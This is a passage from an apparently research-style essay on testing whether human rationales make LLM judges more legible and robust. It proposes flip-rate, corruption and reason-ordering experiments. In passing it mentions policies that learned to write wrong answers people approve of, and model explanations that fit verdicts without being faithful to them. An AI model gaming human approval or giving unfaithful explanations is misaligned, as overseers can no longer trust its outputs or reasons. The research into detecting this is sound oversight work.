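No single row is conclusive. For example, if human reasons improve both measures, the two gains might have a shared cause, or the reasons might have taught the judge two unrelated skills. The corruption test distinguishes these possibilities better.

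Some evidence already suggests that making explanations more convincing can make them less faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models named an edit to the input that would change their own decision. Guiding them with rationales made the edits smaller and closer to the evidence people would cite, but less faithful to the models' actual decisions. Larger models did better on both counts, so the conflict isn't inevitable.

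### Do better reasons cause the robustness?

Because the four judges differ only in their data, any difference in their results must come from the data or from chance. As with Con-J, though, any gain in robustness could come from training on the reasons rather than writing them.

Verdicts with better rationales probably flip less often, but this correlation would appear even if the rationales had no effect, because an easy pair makes it easier both to write a good rationale and to reach a firm verdict. To test whether better rationales make verdicts more robust, experimenters have to change the rationales themselves.

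Researchers could first test the judges without letting them write reasons. Suppose that a judge trained only on labels flips 30% of its verdicts whether or not it writes a rationale, while a judge trained on human reasons flips 18% when it writes its reasons and 28% when it gives only a verdict. Ten of the 12 points of improvement would then depend on the writing. If the second judge instead flipped only 19% without writing reasons, nearly all of the improvement would come from what it learned in training. A judge that has always written reasons may do badly without them because the format is new, so it should get a little practice at giving verdicts alone before the test.

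A finer test varies only the opening line of the judge's rationale. For a random half of the padded pairs, that line is a relevant check that doesn't name a winner, such as "2000 − 1050 is 950". For the others, it is a true but useless sentence of the same length. The judge then finishes its rationale and gives a verdict. If the check prevents flips and the useless sentence doesn't, specific reasons can make verdicts more robust. To learn whether the judge's own reasons do so, the experimenters delete the checks it wrote itself and let it continue from there.

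Another test is to vary whether judges give their reasons before or after their verdict. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had judges decide whether medical and scientific answers met a list of criteria, then trained small policies on the verdicts. Judges that gave the verdict before the critique had the best or joint-best average result in 12 of 16 settings. Their critiques also supported the verdicts more consistently than critiques written first did, in seven of eight settings. A critique written after the verdict can't have caused it, so a rationale can fit a verdict very well without having contributed to it.

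Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. That would explain why the advantage was clearest with the weaker of their two judges. Many of the differences were tiny, though, such as 0.261 against 0.260 on a medical benchmark. Oddly, critiques written too late to affect the verdict still did better than no critiques. Perhaps being told to justify a verdict changes it even before the judge starts writing the justification.

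The four judges could be tested both with the verdict before the reasons and with the verdict after them. If a robustness gain remained when the verdict came first, that would count against the idea that writing the reasons produced the gain.

### Results that would refute the joint claim

The joint claim is that preference feedback, with or without reasons, can make a judge both more legible and more robust. It would be most clearly refuted if every kind of training data that helped readers catch more errors also made verdicts flip more often or made policies worse. The claim would also fail if the gains appeared only with familiar annotators and familiar edits, because the judge would then have learned only to satisfy those annotators and handle those edits.

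If reasons from the wrong pairs worked as well as reasons from the right pairs, the joint gain could still be real, but the content of the reasons couldn't explain it. The judge might instead benefit from longer outputs or a more careful tone.

A result that isn't statistically significant is much weaker evidence against the claim. With 671 judgements for each judge, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points. If the share of errors readers caught were 3 points higher with human reasons, the true difference could range from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 10. The developers should decide beforehand what gain would be worth paying for, say 5 points, and call the claim refuted only if the whole confidence interval lies below that. This would take many more judgements than the test for a 10-point gain.

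A legible, robust judge also doesn't guarantee a good policy. Suppose readers catch more errors in the judge's rationales and its verdicts rarely flip, but the policy trained against it writes wrong answers that people approve of more often, as policies did in Wen and colleagues' experiments. The judge would pass every test on fixed pairs but still be unsuitable for training a policy, which is what developers wanted it for.

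### When people can't judge the answers

All of this assumes that somebody knows which answer is right. Editors can't plant a known error in a proof that no one understands, and people's reasons for preferring one such proof to another would mostly be about style.

Experimenters can approximate the situation by giving readers problems that experts can solve but the readers can't. For example, a chemist would supply the right answer, and people without a chemistry degree would try to catch planted errors. Experimenters could then widen the gap in expertise step by step and measure how quickly error-catching declines. But a chemist can only plant errors they think of, and a policy trained against the judge may find others.

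Some of these tests still work on questions the experts can't answer. Padding an answer shouldn't change the verdict, whichever answer is right, and a reader can try to predict a judge's verdicts without knowing the subject. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains models to predict how edits to the prompt would change their own answers, and making the edits shows whether the predictions were right. But these tests measure only whether the judge is stable and whether its behaviour matches its explanations. A judge with a false belief about chemistry could pass them all by applying the belief consistently and explaining it clearly.
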